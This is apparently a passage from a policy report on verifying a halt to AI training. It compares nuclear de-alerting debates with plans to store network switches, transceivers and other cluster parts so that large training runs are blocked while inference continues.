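This reply is convincing for the United States but weaker for Russia. Russia would have had only two submarines on patrol, with 128 to 400 warheads, and nine to 18 more warheads on trucks hidden in the field. Karas notes that American forces would have fewer submarines to hunt and more time to disable them if the crews were on reduced alert. Blair and colleagues also counted about 2,700 Russian warheads in silos, which an attacker could destroy only by hitting some 340 targets. But Russia kept its silo missiles on alert because its generals feared an attack on that scale.

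Blair also replied that even without de-alerting, governments would race to ready their forces in a crisis by sending more submarines to sea and loading bombers. He is right that critics should compare de-alerting with existing practice, not with a crisis in which neither side races. But this doesn't show that the race would be safer if both sides started with their missiles disassembled.

Much of the danger would be removed if both sides needed the same time to reverse de-alerting, but identical measures would not make those times equal. A Russian SS-18 missile carried ten warheads and an American Minuteman III carried three. If each side restored ten missiles a day, Russia would regain 100 usable warheads a day and the United States 30. But the United States could load its bombers faster than Russia could refit its missiles. Negotiators would have to compare the two sides' entire arsenals,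 and none of the advocates' plans contains a detailed timetable that does so.

The advocates' main reply would be hard to apply to an AI halt, because the halt would forbid a country from keeping some of its training clusters intact as insurance.

### Stored warheads as a target

Moving warheads from hundreds of silos to a few depots would give an enemy far fewer places to attack. Bailey and Barish warn that a handful of weapons might then cripple America's ability to retaliate. They think this would also give an opponent a stronger motive to prepare a secret attack, because a small hidden force would be enough.

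Blair agrees that depots would be tempting targets, so his programme sets up a dispersed reserve before it uses them. Half of the 450 Minuteman silos would hold missiles without warheads, and the other half would hold the warheads. Eleven submarines would each carry 11 unarmed missiles, with the warheads in 11 other tubes on the same vessel. Another 143 warheads would stay at bomber bases. With one warhead per missile, the reserve would total 489 warheads, close to the 500 that Blair wanted each side to have. To disable the land-based missiles, an attacker would have to destroy at least 225 silos, each holding either a missile or its warhead.

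Dispersing the warheads largely answers the objection. Karas reckons that a warhead in an empty silo would be about as vulnerable as it had been on its missile, unless the owner crowded the warheads into fewer silos. But dispersal also shortens the delay, because crews could reunite neighbouring warheads and missiles in days or weeks, compared with weeks or months for warheads in depots.

The reply is much weaker for the depots at the end of Blair's programme. He suggests using 100 empty missile silos as hardened stores, and says that depots should be able to withstand a small nuclear attack. They might not survive a larger one, so the plan depends on his conditions for inspection and the participation of other nuclear powers.

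### Visible re-alerting as a provocation

Restoring weapons to readiness sends a signal, whether or not a government intends one. Senator Bob Smith, whom Bailey and Barish quote, thought other countries would see restoring de-alerted forces as "provocative and destabilizing". In his view, de-alerting would therefore be permanent disarmament in practice, because no president would dare to reverse it in a crisis. Bailey and Barish add that an opponent who expects the United States to hesitate may be more tempted to strike first.

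Ford (2010), in *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time*, also questions how much time de-alerting really gains. Advocates focus on the minutes between a warning and a launch, and by that measure a delay of hours or days is a large improvement. Critics look at the whole crisis. Leaders who know that their weapons will take weeks to prepare may feel they have to start while the dispute is still minor, and the preparations could make it worse. Ford would keep the weapons ready but reduce the pressure to use them quickly by building command systems that survive an attack and adding missile defences.

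Karas, although sceptical, illustrates what a delay could achieve with two gunslingers at a poker table who have left their guns with the barkeeper. They can still fetch the guns and fight outside, but on the way they have time to consider whether the quarrel is worth dying for. Governments could use a similar delay to correct false information and negotiate. But Karas warns that an aggressor might use the delay to seize territory with conventional forces before the nuclear threat against it became credible again.

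Blair's proposed re-alerting procedure might make the signal less alarming, but a government that expected an attack might not follow it. Some advocates at the EastWest Institute's meeting suggested leaving part of the de-alerting invisible so that reversing it would not provoke anyone, but those measures could not then be verified. The objection that re-alerting could be provocative is therefore harder to answer than the worry about storage, because inspectors can only report a return to readiness that they can see. In a halt to AI training, other parties would rely on visible reassembly as a warning, although it could provoke an attack on the data centre as well as a diplomatic protest.

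### Whether existing controls are enough

Some critics denied that there was a problem to solve. Bailey and Barish explain that after an American president orders a launch, officers have to receive and decode the order, and two people with different parts of a combination or key must open the safe that holds the launch instructions. Russia requires three people. Further codes or mechanical locks protect the weapons. Slocombe answered the image of a "hair trigger" by comparing this arrangement to a holstered pistol with its safety catch locked. Bailey and Barish cite the 1995 rocket as a success because Russia detected it, raised its readiness and did not fire.

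These controls are a good, though perhaps incomplete, answer to the fear that a rogue officer or a technical fault could start a war. Blair writes that reviews regularly uncover serious deficiencies and that cyber-attacks are a growing threat. American advocates at the 2009 meeting compared nuclear forces, which have never fought a nuclear war, to "zoo animals who have never hunted in the wild".

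However, the controls would not prevent a launch if a president gave a valid order because of a false warning, since every lock would open as designed. On this point the advocates have the better argument. The 1995 incident supports them more than it supports the critics, because the safeguard that mattered was the judgment officers made within minutes. According to Blair and colleagues, only a third of Russia's modern early-warning radars were working in 1997.

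Karas's more serious objection is that de-alerting would offer the least protection when the risk was greatest. In calm times, a leader is likely to doubt a report of a surprise attack and wait, as Yeltsin did. False alarms are most dangerous during a crisis, when governments may already have returned their weapons to alert. Advocates again answer that a secure reserve might give leaders enough confidence to leave the rest of their forces off alert.

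### Three tests for separate storage

Karas judged each measure by how visible it was, what it cost, how it changed which forces would survive an attack, how long each side would need to re-alert, and how it affected treaties then under negotiation. He found none that convincingly met his criteria for weapons the two countries meant to keep. Several looked promising for missiles already due for destruction, because nobody expected to need them again. If the members of an AI halt see it as a pause, their hardware is more like the weapons the two countries meant to keep.

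The dispute suggests three tests for any scheme that stores hardware in separate parts. Both sides should need the same amount of time to reverse the separation, and negotiators should measure that time by the capability each side regains. If two countries each refit 100 parts a day but one regains three times as much capability, their reversal times are not equal. The comparison also has to account for trained crews, spare parts and anything else that could make one side faster than the agreement assumes.

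Warning must arrive early enough to act on. If inspectors visit a site every 30 days, a measure that takes 24 hours to reverse would usually give no warning, because the work would be finished before their next visit. A measure that takes 60 days would give at least 30 days' warning if the inspectors recognised the work. Bailey and Barish caution that a government in a crisis may treat inspectors as enemy agents and restrict their access. Excluding inspectors would itself be a warning, but others would not know how far the work had gone, so the delay needs to be long enough for them to respond without that information.

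The last test is that neither side should gain by moving first. In the nuclear plans, submarines at sea would prevent such a gain, because they could still retaliate after every silo and depot had been destroyed. The members of an AI halt would need another way to prevent it, such as the ability to stop a training run before it finished.

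## Which parts of a training cluster can be taken away from the accelerators?

The best parts to store are the switches and optical transceivers of the scale-out network, which connects the racks to each other. Technicians can remove them without damage, and large training runs depend on them, while racks that only answer users' questions mostly don't. Memory, power supplies and cooling units are poorer choices because accelerators need them for every kind of work.

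### Why training depends more on the network

Many large clusters carry training traffic on the scale-out, or back-end, network and handle storage and management on the front-end network. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) and *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) both describe clusters divided this way. Nvidia allows the training network to be left out of clusters that will only run finished models.

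Scher and Thiergart estimate how much the network traffic for training differs from the traffic for answering users, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. The model has 405 billion parameters, and each parameter's gradient takes two bytes, so a full set of gradients is about 810 gigabytes. In their calculation, each group of 128 H100s sends and receives one set every 6.2 seconds, or about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. The same group answering users would take in about 85 kilobytes of text a second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

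Removing the back-end network will not stop training if the front-end network can replace it. The gradient traffic of 131 gigabytes a second, spread over the 16 servers in each group, is about 65 gigabits a second per server. According to the technical notes *Meta's H100 clusters*, each eight-accelerator server in Meta's clusters of 24,576 H100s has two front-end network cards of 400 gigabits a second each. Together, these cards could in theory carry 12 times the gradient traffic. The switches behind them may be slower, and the accelerators in each group must also exchange other data, but a separation scheme would still have to cover such a network.

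*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. These recordings would not directly reveal training over the front-end network, because the gradients would stay inside the building. Scher and Thiergart would limit each group's outside connection to about 1 megabit a second. Loading the Llama model would then take 75 days, so they suggest allowing a fast connection at intervals, such as every 48 hours.

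Removing the network switches would also hamper some inference. At 16-bit precision, Llama 3.1 405B does not fit on a single server with eight H100s, so the cluster's owner would have to compress the model or keep several servers connected. A rack that joins 72 accelerators internally avoids this problem. In the 10,000-accelerator cluster that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), storage and training traffic share a network, so removing the switches would also cut the accelerators off from their data.

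### How many parts a large cluster has

The usual way to connect thousands of accelerators is a fat tree, in which layers of switches connect to further layers above them. In its full form, every layer has enough capacity for all the accelerators to communicate at full speed at once. With 64-port switches and three layers, the numbers work out as follows:

- Each first-layer switch uses 32 ports for accelerators and 32 for links to the second layer.
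- A pod has 32 first-layer and 32 second-layer switches, and holds 32 × 32 = 1,024 accelerators.
- Each third-layer switch has one link to each of 64 pods, so the network can join 64 × 1,024 = 65,536 accelerators.
- The pods contain 64 × 64 = 4,096 switches. Their 65,536 upward links need another 65,536 ÷ 64 = 1,024 switches at the top, which makes 5,120 in all.
- There are 65,536 links at each of three levels, or 196,608 altogether. If every link is optical and has a transceiver at both ends, the cluster has 393,216 transceivers.

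The same arrangement of pods appears in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at OpenAI, Microsoft and three chip companies. The formulas in *Opus* (2026), a proposal for cheaper optical networks, also give 5,120 switches and 393,216 transceivers.

In any full fat tree with one port per accelerator, the number of switches is the number of accelerators divided by the ports per switch, multiplied by five if there are three layers or by three if there are two. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes a two-layer network that connects 576 accelerators with eight first-layer and four second-layer switches. With 144 ports per switch, the rule gives 3 × 576 ÷ 144 = 12 switches, which matches the published design.

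DeepSeek's cluster used far fewer switches than the three-layer rule predicts. For 10,000 accelerators and 40-port switches, the rule gives 1,250 switches, close to the 1,320 that *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* lists for the most expensive design in its comparison. DeepSeek needed only 122 because it gave each server of eight accelerators a single network connection and split the cluster into two zones with few links between them. An inspector relying on the rule would have expected about ten times as many.

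The number of transceivers varies almost as much. Short links can use copper cables instead of transceivers and fibre, and *MixNet* (2025) finds copper cheaper for links between servers and the switch in their rack. Some transceivers serve two links, such as the twin-port ones in Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*.

Designers can also reduce capacity in the upper layers of the network. Meta's 24,576-accelerator clusters have only a seventh of full capacity above pods of 3,072 accelerators. *RailX* (2025) calculates that two layers of 64-port switches can join 3,072 chips instead of 2,048 if the upper layer is cut to a third of full capacity, but this also cuts capacity across the whole network to a third.

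The largest recent clusters have dropped the third layer. Araujo and colleagues split each accelerator's 800-gigabit connection into eight connections of 100 gigabits, each leading to a separate network, or plane. A switch that had 64 fast ports now has 512 slower ones, so two layers can join up to 131,072 accelerators. This design needs three-fifths as many switches and two-thirds as many optical parts as a three-layer network. OpenAI and Microsoft have built clusters with four and eight planes and trained frontier models on them. Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026) say in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* that Nvidia's own version can also reach about 128,000 connections in two layers.

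Applied to the cluster of 65,536 accelerators, these changes give the following totals:

| Network design | Switches | Transceivers |
|---|---|---|
| Full three-layer fat tree, all links optical | 5,120 | 393,216 |
| Copper between accelerators and first-layer switches | 5,120 | 262,144 |
| Two-port modules in the switches | 5,120 | 229,376 |
| Top layer thinned seven to one | About 4,240 | About 281,000 |
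| All three changes together | About 4,240 | About 75,000 |
| Two layers with eight planes | 3,072 | About 262,000 |

Inspectors therefore can't work out from the number of accelerators how many transceivers an owner should hand in. They would need to inventory the working cluster before anyone removed a part.

### Transceivers, switches, network cards and cables

A transceiver is about the size of a finger, and a technician can pull it out of its slot without tools. *Opus* puts the price of an 800-gigabit module at $879, so the full set of 393,216 would cost about $346 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that modules reaching from 500 metres to two kilometres can cost 2.5 times as much as those limited to about 50 metres. At a tenth of a litre each with packaging, the full set would fill 39 of the roughly 67 cubic metres in a 40-foot shipping container.

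The transceivers in the accelerators' network cards matter most. Araujo and colleagues disabled 20 links between switch layers one after another, and throughput barely changed because the traffic took other paths. But when the transceiver in a network card fails, the accelerator loses its whole connection. Removing only those 65,536 network-card transceivers would disconnect every accelerator, but the owner could probably refill many of the slots with transceivers from the upper layers of the network. So inspectors would have to collect the transceivers from the switches as well.

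Switches are larger and fewer. The network-equipment maker Cisco sells one with 64 transceiver slots that is two rack units high, about nine centimetres. The 5,120 switches in the example would fill 244 standard racks. At the $1,041 per port that *Opus* gives for an 800-gigabit switch, each would cost about $67,000 and the full set $341 million. Before removing a switch, a technician has to unplug up to 64 cables and label them so that it can be reconnected correctly. But switches are the easiest network parts to count, and a missing one is hard to hide.

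If inspectors removed only the upper layers of switches, sizeable groups of accelerators would stay connected. Without the third layer, each pod of 1,024 accelerators can still train at full speed. If inspectors also remove the second layer, the first-layer switches still connect groups of 32 accelerators, or more where the cabling links several switches through the same servers. In the eight-plane design, each first-layer switch connects 256 accelerators. One complete plane would keep the whole cluster connected at an eighth of its normal speed, so inspectors would need to remove the switches from all eight planes.

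An owner might still be able to connect the accelerators after all the switches are removed. *Opus* replaces ordinary switches with optical ones, which redirect light from one fibre to another without reading the data. In a simulation with 2,048 accelerators, training was about 11% slower than on a conventional network. If repeated attempts to change the light's path fail, the design falls back on a fixed ring that joins all the accelerators at lower speed. An owner who had lost the switches but kept the transceivers might be able to build such a ring by hand, provided each network card had at least two usable connections. This is a good reason to store the transceivers as well as the switches.

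Network cards connect the accelerators to the transceivers. There is usually one for each accelerator, so the example has 65,536. Cisco, for instance, describes racks of 18 trays, each with four accelerators and four network cards. A technician can remove a card from an ordinary server after shutting it down and opening the case, but in Nvidia's recent trays the cards are built in, and removing them is a much bigger job. Spare transceivers and switches are useless without the cards, so removing the cards is harder to work around. The front-end cards can stay, so the server can keep serving users.

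Cables are easy to unplug but a poor choice for removal. Khashab and colleagues describe optical cables as fragile and report that a noticeable share malfunction when a cluster is new, sometimes because construction dust has got into the connectors. Araujo and colleagues add that technicians who repair one link disturb neighbouring links. Pulling out 196,608 links and laying them again would create many such faults. Plain fibre is also hard to count and has many other uses, so it would be better to leave it in place with caps on the ends. But copper cables and optical cables with built-in transceivers would have to go into storage with the loose transceivers, because each is a complete link.

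Scher and Thiergart think plugging and unplugging cables would work for limiting traffic, but may not be desirable in the long term. They prefer equipment that would switch visibly between a fast and a slow setting. That would be more convenient for the owner, but the fast connection would stay in the building, where a government that had expelled the inspectors could turn it back on.

### Memory and storage drives

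Host memory, one of the two kinds of memory an accelerator works with, belongs to the server's ordinary processor, which starts the machine, prepares data and sends work to the accelerators. It usually comes in modules, which are narrow circuit boards about 13 centimetres long that clip into sockets. With 32 modules in each eight-accelerator server, the example cluster would have about 262,000. A technician can remove them without damage, but a server without any memory won't start, so inference would stop along with training. Some servers, including those in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks, don't allow this because the makers solder the memory down beside the processor.

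High-bandwidth memory holds the model's parameters and the intermediate results of each calculation. Manufacturers permanently bond its stacks of memory chips to the base that also holds the accelerator's processor, millimetres away in the same package. While a server memory module exchanges 64 bits of data at a time through a socket with 288 contacts, each stack exchanges 1,024 bits through solder joints less than a tenth of a millimetre apart. No ordinary socket can make that many connections in so little space.

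Removing a stack of high-bandwidth memory would mean heating the package until the solder melted, which would probably destroy the accelerator, and technicians could not put the stack back in a data centre. The stacks can therefore only go into storage with the accelerators. An accelerator such as Nvidia's B200 has eight stacks, so a cluster of 65,536 accelerators has about 524,000. Even if the stacks were detachable, they would be a bad choice for separate storage, because an accelerator can't run a model without them.

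Storage drives hold the training data and saved copies of the model. They slide out easily, and Meta's servers have eight each, one per accelerator. But taking them away would hardly delay training, because the servers could read data over the front-end network from storage elsewhere, and the owner could buy ordinary replacement drives. The drives may also contain trade secrets and users' data, so companies would probably resist handing them to a foreign custodian.

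### Power and cooling

Removing power equipment can't stop training alone, because accelerators use the same electricity for training and other work. If inspectors took half of a cluster's power supplies, the owner could still run about 32,000 accelerators, and could switch off its chatbots to use them all for training. To prevent training this way, inspectors would have to remove so much power equipment that hardly anything worked. Removing the scale-out network leaves every accelerator running but makes it difficult to use them together.

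Rack power supplies convert alternating current into the direct current that the servers use. In Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, they sit in shelves inside each rack, and a technician can generally slide them out one at a time. Suppose the example cluster has 911 racks, each holding 72 accelerators and drawing 120 kilowatts. If each supply provides 5.5 kilowatts, the cluster would need at least 20,000 supplies, not counting spares.

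Site transformers reduce the grid's voltage before the electricity reaches the racks. The same 911 racks would draw about 109 megawatts and need about 44 transformers of 2.5 megawatts each, not counting the cooling system or spares. The transformers are easy to count, but each weighs several tonnes, and moving one requires electricians and a crane. Removing them would also stop the front-end network and the building's cooling unless those had another power supply.

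Cooling units carry heat away by pumping liquid or air through the racks. The example cluster would need about 110 one-megawatt units. They are bulky, and removing them from a liquid-cooled hall means draining and disconnecting pipes. Without them, accelerators under load would soon overheat and shut down, whatever work they were doing. Power and cooling equipment might still be worth removing from a hall that has no permitted work to do, since its owner would lose little from a complete shutdown.

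### How the candidates compare

The table assumes that inspectors also slow down the front-end network. "Training" here means a run across the whole cluster.

| Part | Number in the example | Training blocked? | Ordinary inference spared? | Ease of removal | Ease of counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical transceivers | 75,000 to 393,000 | Yes, if copper links go too | Mostly | Easy | Hard; small, and totals vary by design |
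| Scale-out switches | 3,072 to 5,120 | Mostly; direct links may remain | Mostly | Moderate | Easy |
| Network cards | 65,536 | Yes | Mostly, if front-end cards stay | Moderate in slots, hard if built in | Moderate; usually one per accelerator |
| Cables | About 197,000 links | Only until replaced | Mostly | Slow, with a risk of faults | Hard |
| Host memory | About 262,000 modules | Yes | No | Moderate, unless soldered | Moderate |
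| High-bandwidth memory | About 524,000 stacks | Yes | No | Impossible without ruining the accelerator | Easy; fixed number per accelerator |
| Storage drives | About 65,000 | No | Mostly | Easy | Moderate |
| Rack power supplies | At least 20,000 | Yes | No | Easy | Moderate |
| Site transformers | About 44 | Yes | No | Very hard | Easy |
| Cooling units | About 110 | Yes | No | Hard | Easy |

Storing both transceivers and switches covers the weaknesses of storing either alone. An owner could hold back a few boxes of transceivers without much risk of discovery, but would have trouble hiding the thousands of switches needed to use them across a whole cluster. Storing the transceivers makes it harder to replace the switches with direct links. Inspectors could also check that the transceiver slots in the network cards are empty, much as Podvig and Serrat propose checking that bunkers are empty,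 so they would not have to rely on a perfect count of the stored transceivers.

Storing both would tie up about $687 million of equipment in the full three-layer example. But networking is a small part of a cluster's cost. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024) gives 10% of a data centre's cost as a common budget for it. An owner determined to resume training might therefore buy a second network and leave the first in storage.

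## Do integrated racks and co-packaged optics rule out separation?

Integrated racks and co-packaged optics complicate separation, but they don't rule it out for the systems on sale in 2026. An integrated rack contains dozens of accelerators and the switches that connect them. With co-packaged optics, the transceiver's function is in the switch chip's package, so there is no separate module to remove, but technicians can still remove the whole switch. Separation would largely stop being an option only if makers built the optics into the accelerators.

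### Inside an Nvidia rack

The GB200 NVL72 joins its 72 accelerators with copper. Nvidia lists 18 compute trays, nine switch trays and, at the back, four upright cartridges that hold more than 5,000 copper cables. *Case Study* (Norton, 2025) shows that each compute tray also contains two ordinary processors. The trays slide in on rails, and their data and coolant connectors join those at the back of the rack without anyone plugging in a cable. Technicians can remove the switch trays and leave the accelerators in the rack.

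Removing a switch tray takes some preparation. For Lenovo's version of the rack, *Remove an NVLink switch tray* requires a trained technician to power the tray off before sliding it out. The tool list includes a lift, an air compressor, containers for coolant and a cylinder of nitrogen. The cartridges are much harder to remove. Lenovo's *Remove a cable cartridge from the rack* tells technicians to take out all the trays, disconnect the power and loosen 54 screws before pulling a cartridge free. Inspectors could leave the cartridges in place, because the cables only lead to the switch trays.

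The 65,536-accelerator cluster used as an example earlier would fill 911 of these racks and have 8,199 switch trays. If inspectors removed the switch trays, the four accelerators in each compute tray could still exchange data through the tray's processors, but the rack would no longer work as a unit. That would be a poor choice for a halt meant to preserve inference. Nvidia claims that its 72-accelerator design speeds up training of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model by up to four times and inference by up to 30 times. These are a vendor's figures, and faster chips account for part of both gains, but they still suggest that large models need the scale-up network at least as much for inference as for training. In an Nvidia hall, inspectors should therefore remove the scale-out switches first, and remove the switch trays only where the permitted work involves smaller models.

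Nvidia's newer rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is "now in full production". Technicians can pull out its switch trays while the rack is running, and Nvidia says the rack keeps working with some of them missing. Each of the nine trays carries 28.8 terabytes a second of the rack's total of roughly 260, so leaving three in place would cut the network to about a third of its speed. Inspectors could therefore slow a rack down without breaking it up, but a few hidden trays would also be useful to someone cheating. With every switch tray removed, the four accelerators in a compute tray would share 1,152 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, enough to hold the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B.

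Makers are also trying to shorten repairs. StorageReview reports that a compute tray for the previous rack, the GB300, took about 100 minutes to assemble and that the Vera Rubin design cuts assembly and servicing time by a factor of 18. At that rate, assembling the tray would take less than six minutes. Easier servicing makes parts easier to remove for storage, but it also makes reassembly faster.

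Kyber, another Nvidia rack design, packs the accelerators more tightly and replaces the cable cartridges with a circuit board. Nvidia says that up to 18 compute blades stand upright in each chassis and that switch blades plug into the board from behind. The switches would still be separate pieces, but each chassis would connect more accelerators if inspectors left it intact.

### CloudMatrix 384 and Google's TPU pods

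Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 extends the scale-up network across 16 racks, using optical links between them. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes 12 racks of accelerators and four that contain only switches. The accelerator racks together hold 48 servers with eight accelerators each. Seven switch chips on each server's circuit board connect its accelerators, and each chip has 16 links to the switch racks. That makes 48 × 7 × 16 = 5,376 links, which matches the 112 switch chips with 48 ports each in the four switch racks. If every link had its own transceiver at both ends, there would be 10,752 transceivers, or 28 per accelerator, compared with six per accelerator in the full three-layer network in the earlier example.

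The four switch racks are an obvious thing to store. Technicians could disconnect them and wheel them out, but each of the 48 remaining nodes could still run a fairly large model. According to *StrataCL* (2026), an accelerator has two dies with 64 gigabytes of memory each, so a node with eight accelerators has 1,024 gigabytes. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and would fit at one byte per parameter. It would run less efficiently than with Huawei's own method, which spreads the model over 320 dies across 20 nodes. Technicians could not store the switch chips on the node boards without also storing the accelerators.

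CloudMatrix also has a separate scale-out network. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) says this network can connect several of these systems and older servers. Removing only the scale-out network would leave all 384 accelerators connected at full speed. It would also interfere with inference, since Huawei uses the network to pass intermediate results from the accelerators that process a user's prompt to those that generate the answer. The owner would probably have to move this traffic onto the scale-up network.

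Google's pods of TPUs, its own accelerators, are larger still. In the fourth-generation pod, which Google described in 2023, copper links join the 64 accelerators in a rack in a 4 × 4 × 4 cube. Sixteen fibres leave each of the cube's six faces, for a total of 96 per rack. A full pod has 64 racks and 4,096 accelerators. Fibres from matching positions on opposite faces lead to the same switch, so the pod needs 96 ÷ 2 = 48 switches, each with 2 × 64 = 128 fibres. These are optical circuit switches, like those in *Opus*, and they steer the light with tiny mirrors.

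Removing the 48 switches would split the pod into 64 separate racks. But the switches only pass light along, so the owner could reconnect the racks without them by joining the 6,144 loose fibre ends in pairs. After these 3,072 joins, the pod would work again in a fixed layout, although it could no longer route around a broken rack. Inspectors would therefore also have to remove the transceivers from the edges of the racks and store them. They would need to slow the ordinary data-centre network too, because Google uses it to train across several pods.

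The same rule would therefore have very different effects on the three systems:

| System | Accelerators still joined if inspectors remove only the network beyond the rack or pod | Accelerators still joined if they also remove the scale-up switches |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 | 72 | 4, through the tray's processors |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 8 |
| Google TPU v4 pod | 4,096 | 64 |

An agreement that required each party to hand in its "scale-out network" would leave Google with groups of connected accelerators 57 times as large as those of a company that uses Nvidia racks. Google's newer Ironwood pods, which join up to 9,216 accelerators, would widen the gap. Negotiators would do better to limit how much computing power may stay connected, measured in H100 equivalents, and then work out which parts of each system must be handed in. The right limit depends on what a single rack can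 train.

### What co-packaged optics change

In an ordinary switch, data leaves the chip as an electrical signal and crosses a circuit board to a transceiver at the front panel. Nvidia's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* reports a loss of up to 22 decibels on this path, at which less than 1% of the signal's power arrives. Co-packaged optics shorten the path by placing small optical engines beside the switch chip and connecting the fibre directly to them. The loss falls to about 4 decibels, so about 40% of the power arrives, and each connection needs as little as 9 watts instead of about 30.

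The lasers usually stay outside the package. ServeTheHome explains that light sources tend to fail more often than other parts, so makers put them in modules that technicians can replace. Nvidia's Q3450 switch has 144 ports, each with its own fibre connector. Nvidia's *FRU Replacements* lists 18 laser modules for it with eight lasers each, which makes one laser per port. The chip company Broadcom also uses replaceable laser modules in its Davisson switch, which has 16 optical engines around the chip.

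Putting optics inside the switch is mostly an advantage for separation, because inspectors can take the whole switch without having to count separate transceivers for it. Network cards at the accelerators' end of the link can still use plug-in transceivers, and Nvidia's parts list for the Q3450 includes transceivers and cables. The switches are also becoming larger. Nvidia's SN6800 has 512 ports of 800 gigabits a second. By the two-layer rule from the previous section, 384 of them (3 × 65,536 ÷ 512) could connect the whole example cluster, compared with 3,072 to 5,120 ordinary switches. Inspectors could count 384 large, liquid-cooled boxes in a day, but each box an owner hid would matter more.

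Few of these switches were in use in 2026. *Spectrum-X Photonics* dates the first production use of the Q3450 at the cloud company Lambda to June 2026. In July, TrendForce's *NVIDIA and Broadcom Begin Volume Ramp of CPO Switches* (2026) reported that Nvidia had started shipping its Spectrum-X version to selected partners, while Broadcom was making limited shipments of an older model, Bailly, which Meta had already tested. TrendForce expects large volumes in 2027 and 2028 but gives no unit numbers for 2026. The industry is still investing in removable optics. IEEE ComSoc's *Broadcom’s Open Ethernet Fabric* describes a new plug-in module from Cisco and Nvidia that carries 6.4 terabits a second, eight times as much as an 800-gigabit transceiver. It also describes a rival format from the network-equipment maker Arista.

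Optics in the accelerator's package would be a more serious problem, because fibre would run straight from the accelerator, leaving no transceiver or network card for inspectors to remove. If the fibres led to switches, inspectors could store the switches, but an owner might connect the accelerators directly to each other, as in a Google pod without its mirrors. Inspectors could then remove only the fibres, which are cheap and hard to count, and perhaps the lasers.

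Sources disagree about when this will happen. GII Research, which resells market reports, expects optics in accelerator packages to start spreading with Nvidia's Rubin generation. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that Nvidia was trying hard to keep copper in its scale-up network even in 2027 and 2028. The Vera Rubin rack supports SemiAnalysis's view, because its scale-out switches use co-packaged optics but its accelerators do not.

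### Storing switches, storing lasers or changing the design

Storing whole switches is the best option for hardware that already exists. At the prices in *Opus*, and assuming a co-packaged port costs as much as an ordinary switch port plus a transceiver, the 384 large switches would be worth about $377 million and the 65,536 transceivers in the network cards another $58 million. The owner has already bought most of this equipment, so the cost of the halt is the lost use of it plus labour and storage. Trained staff would have to drain the cooling circuits and unplug the fibres, as they do for Nvidia's switch trays.

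Laser modules would take up far less space. The example cluster would need three layers of Q3450 switches, about 2,276 in total, with about 41,000 laser modules. Each module serves eight ports. Eight ordinary transceivers cost about $7,000, and a module contains only some of their components, so it probably costs no more than that. The full set would then cost at most about $290 million.

But lasers are poor parts to rely on for separation. Owners need spares because lasers fail, and each spare module that inspectors missed could light eight ports. Nvidia requires Nvidia-approved modules and tells customers to leave replacement to its service staff. These rules might slow a company down but would hardly stop a government. Reinstalling the modules is also delicate. Nvidia's *ELS Replacement Procedure for Q3450-LD Systems* recommends inspecting and cleaning the connectors, two or three times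 if necessary, and trying another module if that fails. Storing lasers separately makes more sense as a fallback for accelerators with built-in optics, which may have no better part to remove.

A design rule for future hardware could require every fast link out of a group of accelerators to pass through a numbered part that technicians can remove without damage. The accelerators would have to be able to keep doing permitted work without it. The nearest published idea is the "fixed set" in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a pod of chips that can communicate quickly only with each other. The chips in a fixed set check for unauthorised connections and stop working if they find any. A removable part doesn't need these electronics, but it gives no protection once the owner has found a substitute.

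The rule would add little to the power used by the scale-out network. By Nvidia's figures, keeping one plug-in transceiver for each accelerator would use about 21 watts more than built-in optics. Across the example cluster that is 1.4 megawatts, or about 1.3% of the 109 megawatts that the racks draw. The rule would add much more for an optical scale-up network. A Rubin accelerator sends 1.8 terabytes a second over its scale-up links, as much as 18 transceivers of 800 gigabits a second can carry. Keeping all of those removable would use about 378 watts more per accelerator, or 25 megawatts in all, and makers would have good reason to object. A looser rule would save that power by allowing built-in optics as long as the accelerators could communicate only through a switch. But the maker would then have to block direct links in the chip or its firmware, which an owner might be able to alter.

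Changing only the rack might take one to two years, since Nvidia has released a new version of its 72-accelerator rack about once a year. Changing a chip package would take longer. Nvidia unveiled its co-packaged switches in March 2025, after years of development, and Lambda put one into production 15 months later. If TrendForce is right about 2027 and 2028, the switches will reach large volumes two to three years after the announcement. A rule on accelerator packages would probably need at least three years to take effect, and it would not change accelerators already installed. If Nvidia moves its scale-up network to optics after 2028, governments that want the network to stay removable would have to agree on the rule before Nvidia's engineers settle the design.

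## How much training could be done without the parts in storage?

A single rack of 72 accelerators, with no link to any other rack, could complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about five months. A run matching the largest public estimate for a frontier model would take the same rack about 250 years. But the racks would keep a front-end network for serving users, and developers have learned to train models over slow connections. The effect of storing the parts therefore depends largely on how tightly inspectors limit the front-end network.

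### How much more traffic training needs than inference

Groups of accelerators that train a model together have to combine their gradients at every step to keep their copies of the model the same. Groups that answer users can work independently, because one user's answer doesn't depend on another's.

In a July 2026 MIRI study, Diana Sarbakysh and Art Moskvin estimate the resulting difference in traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. They call each group a node.

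- **Training:** At two bytes per parameter, the gradients take up 1.342 terabytes. A node sends and receives that amount at every step. If a step lasts 10 seconds, the traffic is 2 × 1.342 terabytes ÷ 10 seconds, or about 2.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> bytes a second. They round this to 10<sup>11</sup>.
- **Inference:** An accelerator generates at most about 10,000 tokens a second. At two bytes per token, a node of 72 accelerators needs 72 × 10,000 × 2 = 1.44 million bytes a second, or roughly 10<sup>6</sup>.

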